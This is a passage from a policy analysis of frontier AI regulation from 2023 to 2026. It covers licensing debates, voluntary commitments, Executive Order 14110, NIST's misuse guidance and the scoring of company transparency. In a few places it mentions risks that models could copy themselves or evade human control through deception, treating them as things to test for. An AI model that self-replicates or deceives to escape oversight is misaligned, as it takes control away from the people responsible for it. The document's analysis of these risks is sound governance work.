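As evidence on the last point, Anderljung and colleagues cited examples including Meta's first LLaMA model, though they said these were not necessarily typical. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights only to researchers who applied, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 training LLaMA to imitate an OpenAI model, but later work found that such imitations do not match the original's abilities. The case is therefore stronger evidence that a company can lose control of its weights than that anyone can cheaply copy a leading model.

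"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) proposed three building blocks for regulation. First, companies, researchers and consumer representatives would develop safety standards with government support. Second, developers would be required to register and report their activities, backed by audits and whistleblower protection, so that regulators understand the industry. Third, an authority would enforce the standards by publicly naming offenders, fining them or, in serious cases, keeping them out of the market.

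As a minimum standard, a developer would assess a model's risks, let outside experts examine it, release it only in a way that suits the findings, and repeat the assessment when new information arrives. The options range from unrestricted release to no release. Risk here means marginal risk, so a model that only repeats weapon instructions people can easily find elsewhere adds little risk.

Anderljung and colleagues thought governments could begin immediately with standards and consider reporting rules, but they conceded that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law. They also took internal use more seriously than the Partnership did. They pointed out that thieves can steal a model before its release, and that a company may never release a model it uses to develop other products.

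In December 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published *Safe before sale*, which draws on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines. A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until it has shown the FDA that the drug is safe and effective, and the agency can examine the evidence itself. The institute proposed similar approval points during the development and release of foundation models, with the burden of proof on the developer.

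The comparison with drug approval supports placing the burden of proof on the developer, who knows most about the model and has the most to gain from selling it. It is less helpful for deciding what the developer would have to prove. A drug has a stated purpose and dose, so a trial can measure whether patients get better, but a foundation model has no single purpose. A regulator would have to choose a limited set of dangers to test for, and approval would mean only that the model had passed those tests.

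### A survey of 51 experts

Before most of these proposals appeared, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) surveyed experts on their support for such measures in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. They invited 92 experts and received 51 responses (55.4%) between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Respondents rated 50 statements, 20 of them optional, about what "AGI labs" should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The term covered companies that want to build AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks, as well as Microsoft and Meta.

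The average rating was 1.39. For the average statement, 85.2% of respondents agreed and 4.6% disagreed. Every statement but one had majority support.

| What companies should do | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.9 |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Commission outside audits of models | 1.8 |
| Pause development if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.6 |
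| Keep powerful models closed unless they can show that open release is safe enough | 1.3 |
| Register large training runs with a government | 1.1 |
| Treat internal deployment like external deployment | 1.0 |
| Notify a government before deployment | 0.9 |
| Avoid deploying models far more capable than existing ones | 0.6 |
| Notify other labs before deployment | 0.4 |

Support was strongest for testing and weaker for measures that would involve a government or slow the pace of releases. Company staff gave higher ratings on average (1.54) than people in civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16). But they were less supportive than academics of notifying a government before deployment (0.5 against 1.5), and less supportive than other respondents of pausing. The differences on notification and pausing were not statistically significant. With 25 respondents from companies and 13 each from academia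 and civil society, a real difference could easily go undetected, and an apparent one could easily be due to chance.

The response rate was high compared with earlier surveys of AI researchers, and the most popular measures would have kept majority support even if everyone who didn't reply had opposed them. For example, 50 of the 51 respondents (98%) agreed that companies should commission outside audits, and those 50 are a majority of all 92 people surveyed.

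A bigger problem is who was invited. Schuett and colleagues chose people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and acknowledged that they had probably favoured experts they already knew. They suggested that later surveys include experts in fields such as safety engineering, aviation and nuclear power. Researchers who think talk of AGI distracts from present harms were unlikely to be invited. The survey is therefore good evidence that people in this field, including many at the companies, agreed on a set of practices in spring 2023, but not that AI researchers in general agreed or that the practices work.

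The field was also small, and some people contributed to more than one of these documents. Seven of the 33 survey respondents who agreed to be named also co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, which cites the survey as evidence for its proposals. Markus Anderljung helped to run the survey, led the regulation paper and sat on the Partnership's working group. The documents' shared recommendations therefore partly reflect the views of one circle of people rather than independent agreement.

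Vague wording probably raised agreement too, as Schuett and colleagues suspected. Respondents could agree that companies should commission audits without having to agree on who pays, what the auditor may see or what happens if a model fails. The 50 statements also concerned what companies should do, not what the law should require, and none dealt with licences.

### Whether developers should need a licence

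Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences for releasing a frontier model and, possibly, for developing one. A licence requires a company to get permission before it acts, whereas under ordinary enforcement the authority punishes the company only after it has broken the rules.

The argument for checking a model before release is that some harm cannot be undone. Fines and lawsuits work well when the company can pay for the damage and withdraw the product. But money cannot make up for deaths in an epidemic that a model helped someone start, and no company can withdraw a model once its weights are public. A well-meaning developer may also not know what its model can do. The developer should not be the only judge, because it loses money by delaying release.

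Anderljung and colleagues also considered requiring a licence for development, because a licence for release alone would not cover models that are stolen or used internally. They noted that American law already requires approval for experimental aircraft, and registration for most people who hold certain dangerous germs and toxins. They also cited two American polls in which 52% and 70% of respondents favoured a regulator that approves certain AI systems in advance.

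But they did not propose licensing the models of 2023. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other measures look inadequate. They also said that methods for testing frontier models were at an early stage. This is probably the most serious difficulty, because a licence based on a poor test can hold back harmless models and give dangerous ones official approval.

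Critics also fear that licensing would protect the largest companies. A small company would pay nearly as much to apply as a large one. A $5 million application would add 5% to the cost of a $100 million project and 50% to that of a $10 million one. Large companies can also afford to lobby the regulator and hire its staff. The worry has some basis, since Sam Altman wrote to OpenAI's board in 2022 about making it harder for new efforts to get funded. Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation can strengthen established firms, and suggest subsidies for small developers and waiting periods before officials can take jobs in the industry. A high enough threshold would also limit licensing to very expensive models and spare most small companies, though a growing one would pay the full cost just as it was becoming a serious competitor.

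A university that publishes model weights cannot promise a regulator that it will monitor use and fix faults, as a company that hosts its model can, so a licence that required this would in effect ban open release. Open Future's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* reports that one policy brief described licensing as especially problematic for open developers, and that evidence of added risk from open models was still limited. Anderljung and colleagues call open release an important public good, but compare restrictions on frontier models to keeping a software flaw secret until the maker has fixed it. The comparison is limited because no patch can remove a dangerous ability from weights that people have already copied. Delay can still help if others use the time to prepare, for example by getting companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

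The remaining objection is that a licence would be unenforceable. Developers can move abroad, people who steal or leak models ignore the rules, and regulators cannot independently verify how much computing power a developer has used. Supporters can reply that training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, which are harder to hide than software. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) notes that some proposals would therefore place duties on the companies that supply computing power. This could work against a large company in a country that enforces the rule, but it becomes less effective as older capabilities get cheaper to reproduce. Anderljung and colleagues found that other developers commonly match or beat a new result within one to two years. On that estimate, a licence would delay the spread of a dangerous ability rather than prevent it, and its value would depend on how governments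 used the delay.

Licensing already had prominent supporters in the United States in 2023. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, called for a licensing regime, and the idea came up at a Senate hearing on AI that May, as Anderljung and colleagues note. The White House and the G7 nonetheless began with voluntary commitments, and the EU's negotiators left licensing of developers out of the AI Act when they settled its terms in December 2023. In 2026 Americans argued over licensing again, this time as a matter of government practice.

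## Voluntary commitments and federal reporting rules, 2023 to 2025

While experts debated licences, governments asked developers for promises. The United States, Britain, the G7 and South Korea helped produce four legally non-binding texts on frontier models between July 2023 and May 2024. The US government also imposed one compulsory requirement in October 2023, when President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report on them to the Commerce Department. The requirement lasted less than 15 months.

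### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first companies to sign up, according to a July 2023 fact sheet reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. AGORA is an online archive of AI laws and policies. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the eight commitments. The companies promised to:

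1. red-team their models, using both their own staff and outside experts;
2. share information about dangers with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal staff;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example through watermarks;
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
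7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The red-teaming commitment covered bias and whether a model could help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, help with cyberattacks, control physical equipment, or copy itself. The public reports had to include the safety tests and their results, except for details too dangerous to publish.

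Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which at the time included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The promises on red-teaming and public reports therefore covered none of the models that the companies had already released. It is unclear whether "current" refers to July 2023 or to the date a new model is released. If it refers to July 2023, the commitments now cover many ordinary models. If it refers to the release date, a company whose new models never surpass the best existing ones has no duty under the commitments to red-team them or report on them.

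The red-teaming and reporting commitments also applied only to public releases. A company could use a powerful model internally for a year without having to publish a report on it, though it had promised to protect the weights.

Eight more companies joined in September 2023 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

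### The British list of safety processes

Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did so, according to the government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. To help people compare these policies, the government also published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which lists nine processes a good policy might include. Six came from the White House commitments. The other three were monitoring for misuse, checking training data for dangerous material, and "responsible capability scaling", an early description of what companies now call a safety framework.

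Under capability scaling, a developer defines each risk threshold by what people can observe, so that people with the same information would agree on whether a model has crossed it. The developer also sets lower thresholds that trigger earlier action. For example, a company that will not release a model that can break into a well-defended network unaided might tighten security as soon as a model can break into a poorly defended one, because the next model could be much better. If the agreed safeguards are not ready when a model reaches a threshold, the developer pauses training or restricts access.

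The government acknowledged that no set of tests was likely to detect every risk reliably. It therefore suggested that companies also consider expert forecasts and unexpected behaviour found outside the planned tests.

The British paper covered outside testing in more detail than the White House text did. It advised developers to give independent evaluators enough time, a secure way to fine-tune the model, and access to a version without safety measures. The last two help evaluators learn what a thief could do with stolen weights.

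It also proposed that developers tell governments much more. Before training a model, a developer would explain why the training run was safe enough to start. It would later report any threshold the model had reached, and report again before deployment. It would also report security breaches, serious harm and near misses, even if they involved a model it had never released.

These practices were not government policy. The paper listed them as options, and the British government said it was not suggesting any particular combination. A company could adopt only the two cheapest and still accurately say it was following practices on the list.

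### The G7 code of conduct

The G7 published its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* on 30 October 2023. The code has eleven actions, and several passages closely follow the White House text. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* supported the code because it would extend the American commitments to other countries.

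Under the code, organisations should also monitor systems after release, keep records of reported incidents, publish their risk management policies, and protect personal data and copyright. They should make datasets and development decisions traceable so that investigators can find the source of a fault.

Under the code, organisations should not develop or deploy systems that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", which goes further than anything in the White House text. But the code does not define a substantial risk or specify who decides whether a system poses one, and each country may implement the actions in its own way. The G7 governments promised to develop ways of monitoring whether organisations followed the code.

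### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Zhipu.ai from China, Mistral AI from France and G42 from the United Arab Emirates among them. The signatories reaffirmed the main White House practices, and each agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which France held in February 2025.

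The framework had to state the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, how the company would stay below them, and what it would do if a model reached one. If nothing could bring the risk below the threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The White House text included no such promise.

Each company set its own thresholds, with advice from its government "as appropriate", and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. If two companies got identical test results, one could therefore cancel its model and the other release it without either breaking its commitments. A company could also withhold information from the public if publishing it would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.

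The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations joined the commitments on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025) reported that they were Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai.

| | White House, July 2023 | UK paper, October 2023 | G7 code, October 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming for major public releases | Tests before, during and after training; outside evaluators with deep access | Internal and independent testing, particularly before release | Risk assessment before deployment; internal and external red-teaming |
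| Public reporting | A report on each significant new release | A transparency report, with fuller details for government | A report on each significant release, kept up to date | A safety framework, and information on how the company applies it |
| Security | Limited access to unreleased weights; detection of insider threats | Also supplier checks, activity logs and response plans | Physical, cyber and insider-threat protection | Cyber and insider-threat protection for unreleased weights |
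| Incident reporting | No specific duty; companies share attempts to defeat safeguards | Incidents and near misses, to government | Shared with companies, governments and others, with no deadline | No specific duty; general information-sharing |
| Who signed | Seven companies, then eight more, then Apple | Nobody; six companies published policies on request | No initial list of company signatories; G7 governments issued it | 16 organisations, then four more |

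Incident reporting is the weakest area. Only the British paper described what a report should contain, including the dates, the people affected, the model involved and how the company could have prevented the incident. Companies were more willing to promise tests, whose timing and publication they control, than to promise to report incidents to the authorities.

### How many documents one model needed

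The four texts overlapped, but a developer could not satisfy all of them with one document. In 2024, the Partnership on AI compared the documentation requirements in eight policy frameworks to see how compatible they were.

Suppose a company had signed the White House and Seoul commitments and was preparing to sell access to a new frontier model in late 2024. To meet the White House commitments, it needed to publish a report on the model's abilities, limits, test results and effects on society, and a good system card was enough. To follow the G7 code, it also had to cover risks to human rights and keep the report current.

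The Seoul commitments called for a safety framework, which describes a company's rules for all its frontier models rather than the properties of one. A company that also followed the British advice would record how long the evaluators had worked and what access they had, and would send the government a fuller version than it published.

Some of this variety is useful. A customer needs to know what a model does badly, while a security agency needs to know how well the company protects the weights, and publishing details of that protection could help thieves. But much of the variety came from different governments describing similar duties in different words. A large company can more easily pay people to write several versions than a small one can. And when two companies include different things under the same heading, readers cannot easily compare their models.

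### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on the day the G7 published its code. The order introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for a model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were making it much easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The definition covered models even if they had safeguards against these uses.

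Because nobody can be sure of a model's abilities before training it, the order used training compute as a temporary test until the Commerce Department wrote a better one. The reporting rules applied to:

- models trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations;
- computing clusters in one data centre with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second and very fast connections between machines.

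The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower, which suggests that officials thought a much smaller model could be dangerous in that field. The cluster threshold fits the main one well:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

Large training runs achieve only part of a cluster's theoretical speed. At 40% of that speed, the same cluster would need about 29 days. Because clusters of this size had to be reported, the government would know where a developer could train a model above the main threshold in about a month, even if the developer did not disclose the training.

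Even Llama 3.1 405B fell well short of the order's main reporting threshold. The order targeted the next generation of models, and companies had to report plans to build such models as well as finished ones.

They had to tell the government about:

1. their training activities, and how they protected them from sophisticated attackers;
2. who owned and held the weights, and how they protected those;
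3. the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to make the model safer.

Until NIST published guidance on red-teaming, the third item included the results of any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. During that period, the reporting rule required companies to hand over these results but did not require them to run the tests. The Commerce Department could not use the rule to block a release because of a bad result. The reports went to the government, not the public. The order therefore gave officials early information about a few very large models but no power over their deployment.

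### The Defense Production Act and the end of the reporting duty

Congress had passed no law requiring AI companies to report on their models, so Biden used the Defense Production Act to require these reports. This 1950 law lets a president direct industry for national defence and collect information about what companies can produce. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argued that Biden had exceeded his authority because the Act exists for shortages and supply-chain crises involving physical goods, and earlier presidents had used it that way. It also argued that using the Act to regulate software would set a bad precedent.

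The order justified the reports as a way to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI" for purposes including national defence. This justification is easier to accept for questions about who holds the weights and how well they are guarded than for general safety testing, since a stolen model could help an enemy. Even people who thought the reports useful had reason to worry about the legal basis, because the next president could end the reporting requirement by revoking the order.

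In January 2024 the Biden White House announced that the Commerce Department had used the Act to require reports from developers. The department also proposed that American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models with possible uses in cyberattacks. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports from developers. NIST, part of the department, produced several of the guidelines Biden had ordered.

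Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The revocation ended the reporting duty for developers and cluster owners before the Commerce Department had finalized its quarterly reporting rule. It also ended the instructions to federal agencies that had not yet finished their work.

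The voluntary commitments did not depend on the order, and the White House text did not make them expire when Biden left office, though the officials who had obtained them were gone. Whether companies kept the commitments is a separate question, as is the government testing that some companies agreed to.

### Whether to restrict open weights

The order also required the Commerce Department to examine open-weight models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the resulting report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. The NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being. It found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were necessary or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence about the risks and be ready to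 act if that evidence changed, possibly by restricting some models.

The reasoning is based on marginal risk, meaning the risk an open model adds beyond what closed models and other existing sources already pose. If an open model can guide a novice through steps in making a poison that previously required an expert to be present, the added risk is large, even if parts of the recipe were already online.

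A model's marginal risk depends on what it is compared with. Suppose ten models are released in succession, and each makes a certain kind of attack 10% more likely than the one before. Every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but by the tenth model the attack is about 2.6 times as likely as it was at the start (1.1^10 ≈ 2.6). A regulator can account for this by comparing each model with the level of risk at a fixed date as well as with the latest competitor. However, restricting the tenth model does nothing about the nine that people already have.

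The main objection to waiting for evidence is that nobody can reverse an open release. The British government's 2023 paper therefore advised developers to deploy a model in small or reversible ways first, though it recognised that the benefits to researchers of open models may sometimes outweigh the risk.

If monitoring reveals that an open model is helping terrorists, the government can restrict only later models. Monitoring works better when closed models are ahead, because tests on them show what open models may be able to do some months later. The NTIA's advice to watch and wait was therefore reasonable for 2024 if someone was testing the leading closed models for dangerous abilities and could act before open models caught up. Without such tests, following that advice means doing nothing until harm occurs.

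### NIST's Risk Management Framework and the Berkeley profile

NIST had published general advice on AI before any of these commitments. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use any kind of AI. It groups the work into four functions:

- **Govern**: decide who is responsible for risk and what the organisation's rules are.
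- **Map**: work out where people will use the system and whom it could harm.
- **Measure**: test for those harms.
- **Manage**: decide which risks to deal with first, and how.

A bank that uses a model to approve loans can follow this fairly easily. It knows who the applicants are and can check whether the model treats them equally. The developer of a foundation model gets stuck at the second function because it cannot list all the model's uses.

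Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, adapted the framework to this situation in a November 2023 profile. They advised developers to map likely misuse as well as intended use, set limits on unacceptable risk, use red teams, and decide explicitly whether to go ahead at each major stage of development or deployment. They also divided the work between the original developer and companies further down the chain, according to who has the information and ability to deal with a risk. For example, only the developer can inspect the training process, while a hospital that uses the model knows more about its patients. NIST wrote its own profile for generative AI in 2024, under Biden's order.

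### NIST's draft on misuse

NIST's most specific advice on frontier models is a draft called AI 800-1. The AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST that is now CAISI, published a first version in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The draft has seven objectives, from identifying risks before training to disclosing how the developer manages them. For a model that might find security flaws in software, a developer would proceed roughly as follows:

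1. Before training, predict the model's abilities from similar models already in use.
2. Describe who might misuse it, which steps an attack involves, and which of those the model would make easier. A criminal gang and a hostile state need separate descriptions.
3. Estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, compared with what attackers can do using existing tools.
4. Plan safeguards, and decide what to do if they turn out to be too weak.
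5. Protect the weights if theft would be dangerous, and adjust or halt development if the risk of theft becomes too high.
6. Test the model's abilities, then have a red team try to defeat its safeguards.
7. Release the model only with evidence that the safeguards work, watch for misuse, and disclose how the company manages these risks.

NIST's most useful advice is on testing. It suggests starting with cheap automated tests to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and moving to expensive, realistic ones if the results are unclear or worrying. For example, a model that cannot find a simple flaw in a short program is unlikely to be able to break into a power company's systems, but a model that finds the flaw may still be unable to, because a real attack involves many other steps.

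NIST also tells developers to get the best performance they can from the model during tests, and to compare the red team's skills, time and resources with those of a real attacker. If five testers fail in a week, that is weak evidence that the likely attacker would fail in a year. Developers can partly make up for the difference by giving the testers extra access or dividing the task into easier pieces.

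In the draft, NIST calls many safeguards brittle and warns that people could still misuse a model even if its developer follows the guidelines. The draft covers deliberate misuse but not accidents, although Biden's order also addressed models that evade human control. Like the Partnership on AI's guidance, it lets developers decide how much risk to tolerate.

More than 70 experts commented on the first version of NIST's misuse-risk guidelines, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) praised the effort but asked for a way to report incidents after deployment. It also asked NIST to address networks of AI agents, where misuse of one can spread to others, and to separate predictable risks from those that depend on context, as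 with chatbots. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford, submitted *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, by Schuett, Williams and colleagues. Two of its five authors, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, had also worked on the 2023 survey of experts.

In the second version, NIST put more emphasis on marginal risk and explained how developers of open models could apply the guidelines. It added advice for hosting sites, cloud companies and others in the supply chain, along with long appendices on evaluation methods, chemical and biological misuse, and cyberattacks.

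The second version of AI 800-1 came out five days before Trump revoked the executive order that called for it, and NIST does not appear to have finished it. The last step recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* is the close of comments on 15 March 2025. A March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026) lists three newer documents in the same series, on automated evaluations, statistical models for evaluations, and monitoring after deployment, but not AI 800-1. Developers can still use the draft, but it does not have the official standing of a finished guideline.

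In July 2025 the Trump administration also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the Risk Management Framework. The March 2026 presentation still listed the revised version as upcoming. Work on documentation has continued with *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a first public draft from July 2026 that NIST plans to develop further and submit to standards organisations.

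## Whether developers did what they had promised, 2023 to 2026

The White House set up no system for checking whether companies kept their commitments, and the Seoul commitments left each company to judge its own thresholds. Outside researchers have since tried to check, mostly by scoring what companies publish. These scores measure what companies say publicly, and companies may do more or less than they say.

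### Scores for the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. The commitment on risks to society, for example, became four indicators, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. The researchers then searched what the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024, and gave a company a point only if they found a document that satisfied the indicator. Two people separately scored each company on each indicator and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments.

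The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, at least ten months after everyone else.

Companies did best on helping people recognise AI-generated sound and images, with an average score of 92%. That figure is inflated because many companies that make no sound or image models got the points automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 got no points for it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute gave the institute access to their models.

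A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Apart from the one on public reporting, the commitments didn't require companies to publish evidence of what they had done, and companies have good reason to keep their security for model weights secret. The scoring could also be generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Even a high score is weak evidence that the White House changed a company's behaviour, since a company that tested its models in 2024 might have done so anyway. Wang and colleagues suggested that future signatories publish a report after six months explaining what they had done to meet each commitment.

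### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have used a similar method since 2023 to measure how much developers tell the public, whether or not they promised to. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) introduced 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. They cover the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and computing power; the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards; and what happens after release, including the rules for using the model and its effects on society.

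The researchers score each company on its flagship model, then send the company the result to correct or contest. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that companies clarified or updated their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, and that the average score rose by nearly ten points as a result.

| Edition | Companies | Source of the evidence | Average score | Range |
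|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents that the researchers found | 37 | 12 to 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports that the companies wrote | 58 | 33 to 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven company reports, and the researchers' own search for the other six | 41 | 14 to 95 |

The December 2025 edition is the newest on Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the project's website.

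Developers' average scores for openness rose sharply in 2024 and then fell. Some of this change was real, but changes in the method exaggerate it. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to write their own reports, and the companies used them to reveal new information on about 17 indicators each. The next year only seven of the 23 companies the researchers approached agreed to write one. One that declined said it was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer. Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 scored about twice as high as the rest, partly because they could disclose things that no outsider would have found.

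The researchers also rewrote the test for 2025. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and many of the others became harder. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it deliberately trained for in the later stages of development.

Six companies appear in all three editions: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Their average score rose from 36 in 2023 to 54, then fell to 43 in 2025. This 11-point fall was smaller than the 17-point fall in the overall average, and it left the six above their 2023 level. Meta and OpenAI scored highest of the six in 2023, with 54 and 48, and lowest in 2025, with 31 and 35.

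The clearest evidence of a real decline is that companies withheld information about newer models that they had published about earlier ones. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it trained on. OpenAI stopped naming its cloud provider and published less about how it enforces its rules for users. Mistral's score dropped from 55 to 18, partly because its flagship model used to have open weights and now has closed ones.

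Training data was the least disclosed subject in 2025. On average, companies satisfied 15% of the indicators on its size, content and availability. They also revealed little about how people use their models (25%), computing power (26%) and who uses the models and for what products (29%). No company reported how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, although a model trained on those questions can get a misleadingly high score.

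Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, published the amount of computation used in their final training run, although several legal thresholds depend on it. Google argued that the figure, combined with other details, could help competitors reconstruct its methods. IBM satisfied every indicator on resources and put the cost of its model at about $10 million, so full disclosure is possible. But IBM had less to lose than Google because its model was small, and more to gain because its business customers want this kind of assurance.

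In September 2026 Sam Altman said that OpenAI wanted to "be extremely transparent". Ritchie (2026) replied in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that companies could begin immediately by publishing each model's training compute.

Eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their weights, and Wan and colleagues say that some did so in response to the index. Wang and colleagues had found far less evidence of such protection a year earlier, so some of the zeros they gave may have reflected a lack of disclosure rather than poor security. The two studies aren't independent, though, because Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman worked on both.

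### Scores from an automated reader

The researchers took a year to score 13 companies. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) used language models instead. Their program searched the web for public documents on 50 models, and three language models then voted on whether the documents covered each topic in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. This cost less than $3 in total. Safety tests and severe risks together made up 45% of the score.

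Microsoft, Anthropic and xAI scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The documents lost the most points on deception by the model, 148 out of a possible 200 (four for each of the 50 models). They lost 124 points on false statements (hallucinations) and 116 on child safety.

On the Transparency Index, xAI tied for last place with 14 out of 100. The two results are compatible. The index covered Grok 3 and included many questions about data, computing power and use, on which xAI published almost nothing. The documentation for Grok 4.1, a later model, concentrates on refusals, attacks on the model and dangerous uses, which count heavily in the Atlas. A company can therefore look open or secretive depending on what researchers think the public needs to know.

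A fully automated score may also be unreliable. Wan and colleagues tried an AI agent alongside their own search for information on the six companies that had not written reports. The agent found useful information that people had missed on about 13 indicators per company, but overlooked information on about eight. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, and often only an expert could tell the difference.

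Mamirov and colleagues read 100 model cards on Hugging Face and found 947 different section names, including 97 for information on how to use the model. Mitchell and colleagues had proposed nine standard sections in 2018, but developers who adopted the name "model card" did not consistently follow that format.

### A standard report, and the laws it would overlap with

*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed that every developer regularly publish a report with the same contents in the same order. The idea came from social media. In 2010 Google began to publish the number of government requests it received to remove content or hand over information, and by 2021, 88 technology companies had published similar reports. But each company chose which figures to publish and how to calculate them, so readers could not easily compare companies,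 and outsiders could rarely check the numbers.

The proposal therefore has six principles. Developers would put the information in one place, structure it clearly and give readers the context they need. People outside the company would decide what the report has to contain, all developers would use the same format, and each would explain how it produced its figures. Google's comparison of its Gemini model with GPT-4 illustrates the last principle. Google reported both models' scores on a well-known test of general knowledge, but Gemini's prompt was more elaborate, so the scores were not directly comparable.

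The report would cover the 100 indicators of the 2023 index. A developer that did not want to disclose something would keep the heading for it and, if possible, explain why. Bommasani and colleagues compared the indicators with six policies, as they stood in February 2024, to see how much of this information governments already wanted.

| Policy | Indicators it shares with the proposed report | Who would receive the information |
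|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 30 | The public, companies and government |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a US bill | 20 | The public |
| G7 code of conduct | 12 | The public |
| Canada's voluntary code | 9 | The public and companies |
| White House commitments | 7 | The public |
| Executive Order 14110 | 5 | The US government |

Together the policies covered 43 of the 100 indicators, and three had no requirements on the data, labour or computing power behind a model. The overlap is low partly because the researchers were comparing governments' requirements with a list they had made themselves. Some policies also had requirements that were not on the list. Canada, for example, wanted developers to keep a database of incidents after release.

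A shared report could save developers money if several governments accepted it, but it would be expensive to prepare, and a company could use it as advertising if nobody verified the contents. The May 2024 edition of the index was in effect a trial, and 14 companies filled in such a report. Half as many filled one in the following year, which suggests that public pressure alone won't keep the practice going.

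### What companies report after release

Most published documents describe a model as it is at release. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, by Pratt and Tanjaya of the Partnership on AI, covers what companies disclose afterward. It examines four practices: sharing information on how people use a model, supporting research on its effects on society, reporting incidents and rule violations, and sharing user feedback.

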